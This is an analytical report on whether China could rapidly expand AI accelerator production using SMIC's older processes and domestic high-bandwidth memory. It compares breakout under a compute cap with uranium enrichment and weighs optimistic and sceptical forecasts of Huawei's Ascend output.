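# Could a state cut off from leading-edge foundries surge its AI compute with older processes and domestic chips?

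## What a surge of AI chips from older factories would involve

Developers train and run large AI models on accelerators, chip packages built to do the large amounts of arithmetic these models need. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, makes almost all the advanced silicon in them. A state that TSMC is barred from supplying can still design its own accelerators and make them on older equipment, if it accepts chips that do less work for the same power and fail more often in manufacture. China is the only country doing this at any scale. Its ability to expand production quickly already matters to chip companies and defence planners, and would matter more under an international limit on AI.

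Most proposals to limit AI development rely on limiting compute, the processing power available for AI, because governments can count chips more easily than ideas. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Under a compute cap, the safety margin depends partly on what a party could do after withdrawing, which depends on the chips it already holds and how fast it could make more without foreign foundries. The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, calls it especially worrying if a country joins, builds up an AI chip supply chain while a member, and then withdraws.

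### Breakout, in uranium and in chips

Arms controllers call such a departure breakout, and breakout time is how long a state takes to get from the decision to the forbidden capability. The terms come from uranium enrichment, in which centrifuges raise the share of the fissile isotope from under 5 percent, enough for a power reactor, to about 90 percent, which a bomb needs. There, breakout time is how long a state would take to enrich enough uranium for one weapon, an amount that the Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* puts at 25 kilograms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stock so that breakout would take at least a year. One former US official described that as long enough to organise an international response. By May 2025, when Iran was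 well past those limits, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that breakout would probably take less than a week.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, applies the idea of breakout time to compute, defining it as the time an actor would need to carry out particular prohibited AI activities. It lists secret chip production as one route. It leaves open how much performance a state loses by using lower-end factories, for example whether the factor is 1.3 or 5.

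The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* explains that enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about nine tenths of the effort of reaching 90 percent. A stock of partly enriched uranium therefore drastically shortens the time needed for breakout. A stock of finished logic dies or imported memory would do the same for a surge in AI chip production.

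Other features of the nuclear comparison transfer badly. *AI breakout time*, a forum post of September 2026 that proposes a breakout target of two to three years for an AI pause, concedes that a large and poorly monitored stock of AI chips already exists, and that chips, unlike bombs, help their owner make further progress. There is also no equivalent of the 25 kilograms, because the amount of compute that would make a breakout dangerous depends on where the cap sits and how efficient training methods have become by then. Secrecy matters less on the manufacturing side, at least for now. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that a hidden factory could not make frontier AI chips, given the size and complexity of the plant. A chip breakout would mainly use known factories, and the uncertainty is how fast they could produce chips.

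### The parts of an accelerator and the chain that makes it

An AI accelerator has two main parts, a logic die and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. HBM consists of stacked memory dies beside the logic die, which hold the model's data and transfer it to the logic die at high speed. Both parts sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very dense wiring. A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, according to a 2026 study of Huawei's chips by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, so designers now put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM.

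Making one takes five steps:

1. A design firm lays out the circuits.
2. A foundry prints the logic dies on silicon wafers.
3. A memory maker produces and stacks the HBM.
4. A packaging plant joins dies and stacks on the interposer.
5. A system builder wires the finished accelerators into servers and then into clusters.

Whichever input runs short limits how many AI accelerators a state can produce. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for instance, has two logic dies and 128 gigabytes of memory, or eight 16-gigabyte stacks. Making a million 910Cs would require two million working logic dies and eight million working memory stacks, plus extras to cover packages that fail in assembly. Doubling die production would not add any accelerators if there were no memory stacks for the extra dies.

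Outside China, the AI chip supply chain depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates advanced logic and advanced packaging, that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM at scale, and that only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that many steps of the AI chain have one to three companies, whereas each controlled item in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

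China is building its own supply chain for AI chips. Huawei, the telecommunications and electronics company, designs the leading Chinese accelerators and builds them into systems. SMIC, the country's top foundry, makes logic dies. CXMT, its largest maker of DRAM (ordinary working memory), has begun to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), currently the scarcest part. Packaging is a relative strength because firms such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades.

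### What a process node is

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer, and finer patterns fit more transistors into each square millimetre. A process node is a generation of this manufacturing. Names such as "7 nm" and "3 nm" once referred to a length on the chip but are now just labels, so transistor density is a better guide. By Epoch AI's figures, TSMC's N3P process fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, while N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production, fits 113 million. Analysts disagree about what to call N+3. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, expected it to be a "5 nm" process with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre, but Epoch AI classifies the actual process as 7 nm.

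Talk of China's "older chips" tends to run together three kinds of manufacturing:

- Mature nodes, usually 28 nm and larger, supply cars, appliances and industrial equipment.
- The 14 nm generation lies between these and the modern accelerator, and US policy has treated chips finer than this as the ones to deny.
- The 7 nm and 5 nm classes are the processes on which Huawei's accelerators depend. TSMC was making 7 nm chips in 2018. SMIC reaches similar density with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, an older technique that needs several exposures to draw a single fine pattern.

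A large Chinese capacity at 28 nm is not evidence of a large capacity for accelerators, but it is relevant because much of the equipment overlaps. Patel and colleagues wrote that most of the etching, deposition and inspection tools for 7 nm can plausibly also be used on a 28 nm line, and alleged that SMIC had bought tools for 28 nm and used them for 7 nm. Mature plants could therefore be a reserve of machines in an emergency, though stripping them would deprive the rest of the economy of the chips they make.

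### The controls that created the case

China took this route under pressure from export controls. In 2020 the United States barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei, which had been the first company to release a chip on TSMC's 5 nm process. ASML has never delivered an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to China, because the Dutch government has withheld permission since 2019. EUV prints the finest patterns in fewer steps. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the US controls of October 2022, which covered advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, as the first sweeping ones. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that had slower links between chips but the same arithmetic speed. In October 2023 the United States extended the rules to cover those versions and more equipment. The controls of December 2024 added HBM.

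China is still only partly cut off in 2026. By Epoch AI's account, Huawei obtained roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through an intermediary before the scheme came to light. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment and lawfully buys advanced AI chips in large volumes. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese firms in return for a quarter of the revenue. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, criticised the decision as a threat to the whole system of controls. Congress, however, has been moving to tighten the rules on chips and tools, and in July 2026 three bills that would do so looked likely to join the Senate's defence bill, according to an item from Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

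China's present chip output is an imperfect guide to what it could produce in a surge, because the chips are made with foreign machines and use some foreign dies and a good deal of foreign memory. After a breakout, other states would presumably stop any remaining trade, and a surge would have to rely on what was already in the country.

### The Ascend line and the H100-equivalent

Huawei's accelerators are called Ascend. The table gives specifications from Epoch AI. Its last column shows peak arithmetic speed in H100-equivalents, the common unit for comparing chips, where Nvidia's 2022 H100 equals 1.

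| Ascend chip | Production | Logic process | Memory | Memory bandwidth | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | 2024–25 | 7 nm class | 64 GB | – | – |
| 910C | 2025–26 | 7 nm class, many dies from TSMC | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | about 0.8 |
| 950PR | from early 2026 | SMIC N+3 | 128 GB, probably not HBM | 1.6 TB/s | 0.5 |
| 950DT | late 2026 | SMIC N+3 | 144 GB (also 96 GB) | 4 TB/s | 0.5 |
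| 960 | planned for 2027 | SMIC N+3 | – | – | about 1 |
| 970 | planned for late 2028 | probably SMIC N+4 | – | 14.4 TB/s | about 2 |

We convert chips to H100 equivalents by dividing their peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. An Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as about 0.5 of an H100. We multiply that ratio by the number of chips to convert a whole batch. The entries for the 960 and 970 assume that Huawei meets its plan to double performance with each generation.

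The entry for the 910C is calculated from Epoch AI's production estimate for 2026, which is 1.5 million Ascend chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. About 1.07 million of those chips are 950s, which provide about 540,000 H100-equivalents. The other 430,000 chips are 910Cs, so they must provide the remaining 340,000, or 0.79 each.

Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's newer chip is weaker than its older one, partly because its dies are smaller. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them from TSMC, while the 950 has two of about 400, probably because smaller dies are less likely to be ruined by defects in SMIC's process. The rest of the gap comes from number formats. The 910C has no 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit rate with the H100's 16-bit rate, which is half the H100's 8-bit rate. In operations per second, a 950 working in 8 bits (1,000 trillion)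 is faster than a 910C working in 16 (about 780 trillion). Such conventions can noticeably change a forecast of Chinese output in H100-equivalents, even if factory capacity stays the same.

The unit also doesn't measure memory bandwidth. The 950PR and 950DT use the same logic dies and both score 0.5, but the 950DT has two and a half times the bandwidth, roughly the same as an H100. Bandwidth hardly matters while a model processes a prompt, which is heavy on arithmetic, but it matters a great deal when the model generates its answer, because the chip must then fetch the model's parameters from memory again and again.

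Counting in H100-equivalents also leaves out networking. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 accelerators in one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and for some workloads the larger network makes up for part of each chip's weaker performance. But Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to perform worse in practice than their H100-equivalents suggest. The unit is good enough for comparing orders of magnitude, but a 30 percent difference between two estimates means little.

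### Three views

In 2023, Patel and colleagues made an optimistic case that older processes were enough for China. They argued that SMIC's 7 nm process was sound, that DUV tools were available in quantity, and that 30,000 wafers a month at a 50 percent yield could supply over 10 million dies of H100 size a year. They wrote before the HBM controls, when they could still say that no packaging or memory equipment was restricted.

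Epoch AI is among the sceptics, who think domestic production will stay too small. It puts Huawei's 2026 total at 880,000 H100-equivalents, under 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. With only Chinese-made HBM, it thinks Huawei's share could stay near 1 percent through 2028.

A third group would monitor the factories regardless of what they currently produce. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections, production caps and verified shutdowns among the available measures. Koopmanschap and Barten include halting production at any plant whose output inspectors cannot track.

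Optimists and sceptics disagree mostly about quantities. They differ over how many good logic dies SMIC can make, how far stacking and clever design can make up for older transistors, and whether CXMT will produce memory in volume or stockpiled foreign memory can cover the gap until it does. They also differ over whether many weak chips can train a frontier model without using too much power or money, and whether the factories could keep running, let alone grow, without imported tools.

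Advocates of monitoring can accept all the sceptics' figures and still disagree with them, because Nvidia's output is the right comparison for a commercial race, but under a cap the relevant comparisons are with the amount the cap allows and the time other parties need to react. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest data centre satellites can reliably detect holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's estimated production for 2026 would fill 88 data centres of that size.

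## The case that older processes are enough

Optimists about China's domestic route accept that SMIC is years behind TSMC. They argue that a state can make up for the gap mainly with more money and electricity, both of which it can find, and that developers have already trained frontier models on chips no denser than SMIC's. They also say that American forecasts of Chinese output have been too low. Huawei argues that good system design can make up for older transistors.

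### Frontier models trained without EUV

OpenAI trained GPT-3 and GPT-4 on chips that TSMC made with DUV machines alone. GPT-3, from 2020, used Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm chip. By OpenAI's published count, the training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, roughly what 10,000 V100s did in 15 days. OpenAI has never released the figures for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. A leaked account from that year describes about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days, for a total of about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. TSMC made the A100, a 7 nm chip, using multipatterning, a technique SMIC uses now.

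An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and Huawei's Ascend 910C about 780 trillion. On paper, 10,000 910Cs would match GPT-4's reported cluster, and about 1,600 would match GPT-3's. Huawei claimed at its annual conference in September 2026 that more than 1,000 "super-nodes" of linked 910Cs were in use, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each is the 384-chip version, together they can perform as many operations a second as 38 GPT-4 clusters.

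Frontier training runs now use far more compute than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 came out less than three years after GPT-3 and took about 67 times the compute, so compute grew more than fourfold a year. If training runs kept growing at that rate for another three years, one in early 2026 would need about 85 times GPT-4's compute. Finishing it in three months would take roughly 670,000 H100-equivalents, about three quarters of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

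The work has also changed, because developers now devote a lot of compute to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that most of this compute goes to generating the attempts, which requires memory bandwidth. They consider memory slower than HBM unsuitable for leading models trained this way. Huawei has since built the Ascend 950PR around such memory. The chip's memory bandwidth is about the same as that of the first A100s, which was good enough in 2022.

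The precedent shows that a state with SMIC's process could train models as capable as the best of 2022, provided its chips and software work reliably in large clusters. With the same hardware that was used for GPT-4, it would probably train a better model, because training methods have improved.

### A state that ignores the price

In 2025, SMIC gave AI chips only a small share of its most advanced capacity. Patel and colleagues attribute this to poor 7 nm yields, which are worst for large dies like the Ascend's and make small phone processors better business. A government could order SMIC to make more AI chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them.

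They also think China could lose Huawei's phone chips without much trouble, because Oppo and Xiaomi get theirs from TSMC. In a breakout, TSMC could well stop serving Chinese customers altogether, and Oppo and Xiaomi would lose their supply too. But a government that had decided to break an international agreement would presumably tolerate a shortage of new phones.

The same reasoning applies to equipment. ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV lithography machine that China could still buy in 2025, can make 7 nm-class logic. Patel and colleagues think it could probably make chips at finer nodes if someone ignored or subsidised the low throughput and yield. Memory makers can likewise use older bonding machines for HBM and run them more slowly, at little extra cost. Huawei already spends like a company with a political backer. Its purchases of chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion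 in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

This argument treats low yield as a cost, as a company that can order more wafers would. But a state cut off from foreign suppliers has a fixed number of machines, at least for a while, so low yield also means fewer chips. If a wafer has room for 80 large dies, a 30 percent yield gives 24 working ones and a 60 percent yield gives 48. A subsidy can cover the cost of the 56 dies that fail at the lower yield, but it can't make them usable. Money also does little to shorten production time. SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes, according to JP Morgan estimates relayed by SoylentNews.

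Ignoring costs helps most with logic chips, because their production lines already exist. Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC's advanced capacity could support more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if there were enough memory, but that Chinese-made HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. CXMT could in principle make tens of millions of HBM stacks with less than half its wafers, but in September 2025 it lacked the tools to convert its ordinary memory lines.

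### Forecasts that came out too low

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of US export controls, gave a House subcommittee an estimate of Huawei's Ascend output. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying that "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". He also warned against a false sense of security, since China was catching up quickly. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) gave the figure as the number of chips Huawei would be able to make, and critics who call it wrong usually take it in this sense.

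Later counts of all Ascend chips are about four times as high. *Huawei потеснила Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-процессоров* (Многословный, 2026) reports that the market research firm IDC put 2025 shipments at 812,000. Bloomberg's sources implied a much lower number for the 910C alone. They said Huawei planned to make 600,000 in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

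| Source | What it counts | Figure for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | Production capacity | At most 200,000 |
| IEEE ComSoc, from Bloomberg | 910Cs only | About 300,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | All Ascends, with dies from TSMC or SMIC | 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs |
| Многословный, from IDC | Ascend shipments | 812,000 |
| Epoch AI | Ascends produced | 800,000 |

As a forecast of Huawei's shipments, Kessler's figure of 200,000 was wrong almost as soon as he gave it. IDC figures reported by Baptista and Pan in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* show that Huawei shipped more than 300,000 Ascends in the first half of 2025 alone.

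But Kessler spoke of capacity, and he may have meant only chips with Chinese-made logic. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC before that supply stopped. Each Ascend 910C takes two dies and each 910B takes one, so the Ascends they list for 2025 needed about 1.5 million. The 2024 Ascends, mostly 910Bs, needed somewhat more than half a million. On paper, TSMC's dies could have supplied every Ascend of both years, even if a fifth of the packages failed in assembly. A Chinese capacity of 200,000 chips is therefore compatible with shipments of 800,000.

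The 200,000 figure may still have been too low. Patel and colleagues call it "significantly off the mark" and expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for about 1.5 million Ascends. But they also write that Huawei's output would have been much lower without the TSMC dies, which is hard to reconcile with such a high estimate for SMIC. It is also unclear from Kessler's quoted words which chips he was counting.

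Patel and colleagues then predicted that, without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 because the foreign HBM would run out. IDC counted 572,000 in the first half of 2026, and Epoch AI expects 1.5 million for the year. Yet Epoch AI thinks Chinese-made HBM will go into only about 240,000 of those chips, close to what Patel and colleagues had predicted. Their forecast for total production was too low mainly because Huawei put slower memory in half its chips and still had foreign HBM for many of the rest.

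The best evidence for the optimists in this record is that analysts who correctly identified a shortage still underestimated how far Huawei could work around it, though the workaround produced weaker chips. Optimistic figures have also been wrong. Two years after Patel, Ahmad and Xie wrote of over 10 million dies a year, Huawei was shipping Ascend chips containing about 1.5 million dies, many of them made by TSMC.

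### Huawei's own case

In May 2026 He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's chip business, presented what the company calls the Tau Scaling Law. Chipmakers have traditionally improved chips by shrinking transistors. Huawei (2026) proposes using tau, the time it takes to compute and move data, as the guiding measure instead.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. The time a job takes equals the number of operations divided by the product of the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, and the fraction of that speed the chips achieve. Smaller transistors mostly raise the peak speed. Designers who can't shrink transistors can still link more chips together and keep the chips from waiting for data. A cluster that goes from 30 to 40 percent of its peak speed does a third more work with the same chips.

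Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding, and projects transistor densities comparable to a 1.4 nm process by 2031. The first commercial test is the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone chip from September 2026. Huawei claims a 55 percent gain in density for the chip, according to DIGITIMES (2026). The technique has not yet appeared in accelerators, and Epoch AI does not expect it there before 2030. Despite its name, Tau scaling is a design programme, and its main results are still to come. Until LogicFolding reaches accelerators, Tau scaling for AI means bigger packages, larger networks and better software.

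Huawei's schedule is firmer evidence, though it too comes from the company. In an April 2026 presentation, Huawei (2026) still listed the Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027. At its September conference, it moved the first version, the 960DT, to the first quarter of that year. The 960PR is now due in the third quarter, one quarter earlier than planned. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* lists the 960DT's planned memory as 288 gigabytes, with 9.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth.

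A launch date shows when a design will be ready, but not how many chips will follow. Each 960DT will also need twice as much memory, the scarcest input, as a 950DT. There is also some gap between Huawei's announcements and its products. The company describes the Atlas 950 SuperPoD as having up to 8,192 accelerators and says it is in large-scale commercial use, but the one it showed publicly in July 2026 had 1,024, as Tom's Hardware notes.

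Huawei's boldest claim is that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, made the claim in September 2026 but admitted that market figures are hard to collect, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* points out that the claim came without sales figures or independent verification. By IDC's count, Nvidia still led in the first half of the year, shipping 678,000 accelerators in China to Huawei's 572,000. Huawei may have passed Nvidia over the summer, or it may be counting differently. Estimates of market share also vary. The brokerage Bernstein forecast about 50 percent for Huawei and 8 percent for Nvidia in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), while IDC put Huawei at 28 percent and Nvidia at 34 percent in the first half.

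Even if Xu is right, both governments had largely shut Nvidia out of China. Washington required H200s bought by Chinese customers to stay in China, while Beijing told its companies to use Nvidia chips mainly abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* attributes customs delays to this contradiction. Nvidia's decline accounts for most of the change in the two companies' relative positions, since its shipments to China fell by about 530,000 chips between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while Huawei's rose by at most 270,000.

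Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, argues more broadly that export controls have created an industry able to grow on its own. It says demand for AI raises chipmakers' profits, which pay for research and further growth, and cites a 123.4 percent rise in SMIC's quarterly profit. But profit is a poor guide to accelerator output because SMIC also makes chips for phones, cars and appliances.

Shipments are a better guide to what a surge could build on, and Huawei's rose by up to 90 percent in a year. To reach Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 Ascend chips in the second half of the year, over 60 percent more than in the first. Xu said Huawei lacks the capacity to meet demand even within China. He also conceded that its chips are weaker than imported ones, but argued that Chinese buyers should prefer Huawei's because no foreign government can cut off the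 supply.

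## The case that the domestic route stays too small

Sceptics accept that China can make working AI chips without TSMC, but expect it to make too few. Epoch AI sets out this view most fully in a 2026 report that models Huawei's output through 2028 and sketches a scenario for 2030. Somala and Bye (2026) summarised the view in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* after Huawei brought forward its next chips. They think Huawei will "almost certainly not" catch up by 2030, and will stay about four years behind Nvidia in both chip performance and total output.

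### Counting chips by their memory

Memory is Huawei's scarcest input, so Epoch AI starts with the memory the company can obtain in 2026. It calculates how many chips each supply of memory is enough for, then converts that number to H100-equivalents. The table gives its median estimates, counting each 950 as 0.505 H100-equivalents and each 910C as 0.79.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
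|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | probably slower Chinese-made DRAM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The evidence behind these rows varies in quality. The 750,000 950PRs are a production target, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* predicted that Huawei would fall short of demand even if it met that target. The 910C figure depends on how much foreign HBM Huawei had left, and Epoch AI calls its own smuggling estimate highly speculative.

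Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report, relayed by the Taiwanese news site UDN in *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, that Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025. But the report includes about 750,000 Ascend 950s of all types, whereas Epoch AI counts 750,000 950PRs and another 320,000 950DTs. If the other 750,000 chips in the report were all 910Cs, Huawei would produce about 970,000 H100-equivalents and would need far more foreign HBM than Epoch AI thinks it has.

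Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese-made HBM relies on forecasts from SemiAnalysis, the research firm of Patel and colleagues. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to be starting 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, then 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of this memory falls from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese designers compete for it. It also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, all of it for Huawei.

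Accounting for two delays cuts the 2026 estimate from almost a million chips to 240,000. CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of the year, and Epoch AI allows five months for a memory wafer to end up in a finished chip. The larger number is roughly a year's production at the December rate. If the SemiAnalysis forecast holds, a state that began a surge at the end of 2026 would therefore start from a much faster rate of memory production than the year's total suggests.

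### The comparison with Nvidia

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. That is about 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and the average Nvidia chip provides about 6.6 times as much compute as the average Huawei Ascend (3.9 H100-equivalents against 0.59). Nvidia's total compute is therefore about 26 times Huawei's, or 25 times in Epoch AI's rounder figures. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals that most favor Huawei, its total is only 6 percent of Nvidia's.

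Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's lead per chip to grow. In 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Rubin, the B300's successor, will be about 17.5 times as fast as the 950. The Rubin figure is based on the 950 being Huawei's best chip in 2027. But the Ascend 960DT is now due early that year, and a chip twice as fast as the 950 would cut Rubin's lead to about 9 times.

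Somala and Bye took the new schedule into account. They note that Huawei now aims for a sevenfold gain over two generations, up from fourfold in the earlier roadmap, partly by favouring low-precision arithmetic. Their conclusion did not change, because an earlier launch does not give Huawei any more memory, and a faster chip raises total output only if Huawei can get the memory to go with it.

### Output with Chinese HBM alone

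Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign HBM stockpile during 2026. To estimate what Huawei could sustain afterwards, Epoch models the company's output using only Chinese-made HBM. That output is about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or half a percent of Nvidia's, and just under a million in 2028, or about 1 percent. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much.

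Epoch AI splits the gap into two factors:

gap in compute = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per gigabyte of HBM

Usable HBM is the memory left after manufacturing and packaging losses. The calculation is 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200, for 2026 and 11 × 9, or about 100, for 2028. The same method works for memory bandwidth.

| Nvidia's lead over a Huawei with only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
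| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| **Total compute** | about 200× | about 100× |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | 71× | 32× |

In this model, Huawei's memory shortage eases quickly as CXMT expands and its yields improve. But Nvidia keeps increasing the arithmetic its chips do per gigabyte of memory, so the overall gap only halves. Huawei does better on bandwidth, with 3.2 percent of Nvidia's total in 2028.

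The rise from 2.7 to 9 is partly due to Huawei's choice to give its chips more memory relative to their compute. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs of 2026 have 96 gigabytes for about 0.5 H100-equivalents. The 960DT is due to have 288 gigabytes for about 1, so each gigabyte will support a third less compute. A government that cared more about total compute than about commercial appeal could order chips with less memory. Epoch AI points out that such chips would need more logic for the same amount of memory, and SMIC's wafers might then run short. The figure of 9 also depends on how much memory Nvidia gives the Rubin Ultra. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, but reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte.

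The 1 percent figure also leaves out the 950PR, which is a more serious problem when applying the figure to a state that is cut off. Epoch AI excludes that chip because it does not use HBM, though Epoch thinks the chip's memory could come from Chinese factories. Adding the 750,000 950PRs to the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM gives about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2.2 percent of Nvidia's output. That is still a small share, but it is four times the HBM-only model's estimate for the year. The additional chips are best at processing prompts, and Huawei's roadmap through 2029 shows no plan to keep using slower memory. Epoch AI accepts that a severe enough shortage could change the roadmap.

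### Much larger memory supplies

Epoch AI tested its conclusion against two far more generous assumptions. One is that Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it. Huawei's output would then rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

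The other is a rough calculation for 2030. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese memory makers start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year, well above the 1.4 million in some forecasts, and use 30 percent of them for HBM. That would be 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times the level at the end of 2026. The calculation also assumes that Huawei puts the memory into the Ascend 980. That chip has no published specifications, and Epoch AI assumes it has 384 gigabytes of memory and eight times the 950's speed.

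The result is 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, two years earlier. If each chip equals about 4 H100s, Huawei would be making 3 to 4.5 million chips. With 1.4 million DRAM wafers instead of 2 million, the same calculation gives roughly 8 to 13 million H100-equivalents.

All of this assumes that memory stays the limit. If logic dies or packaging ran short first, Epoch AI's estimates through 2028 would be upper bounds. Forecasts of China's logic capacity differ widely. According to UDN, Chinese chipmakers plan to increase output from about 30,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. Morgan Stanley expects about 50,000 by 2030, up from 8,000, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tự chủ 76% chip GPU AI*. The starting figures are so far apart that the two probably count different production lines,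 but the projected growth also differs, from about sixfold in Morgan Stanley's forecast to about seventeenfold in the chipmakers' plans.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, also sees logic as the weak point. UDN reports that he told investors production capacity would be the main constraint on Chinese AI chips from 2026 to 2028, and that he blamed advanced processes for the shortage. He expected the shortage to ease considerably in about five years. He agrees with the sceptics about the near term, but he disagrees about the cause and is more hopeful about later years.

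### Other estimates of China's output

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire reached a similar result by assuming production numbers instead of modelling memory. In his high case, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and its output falls from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 4 percent and then 2 percent. In his median case, Huawei makes half as many chips, and its output falls from under 3 percent of Nvidia's to 1 percent.

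McGuire described 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimates, but Huawei made about that many. His conclusion still holds because the gap is so large that even doubling Huawei's output leaves it at around 5 percent.

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, gives a lower figure for China's output, 1 to 4 percent of US production in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026. It estimates that without exports or smuggling the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China in 2026. The range is wide because the ratio depends on the number format. The B300 is three times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, and the institute assumed that Huawei's chips had no 4-bit mode. The Ascend 950 has one, so the upper end of the range now looks too high.

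Nvidia has argued the opposite. While seeking permission to sell to China, it told the US government that Huawei would sell 1 million AI chips in 2025, about a quarter more than it did, and had the flexibility to meet world demand, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026). Nvidia also cited Huawei's stock of chips from TSMC. Lennart Heim, a researcher on chip policy, replied that Huawei would not have gone to TSMC if it could have made that many chips itself.

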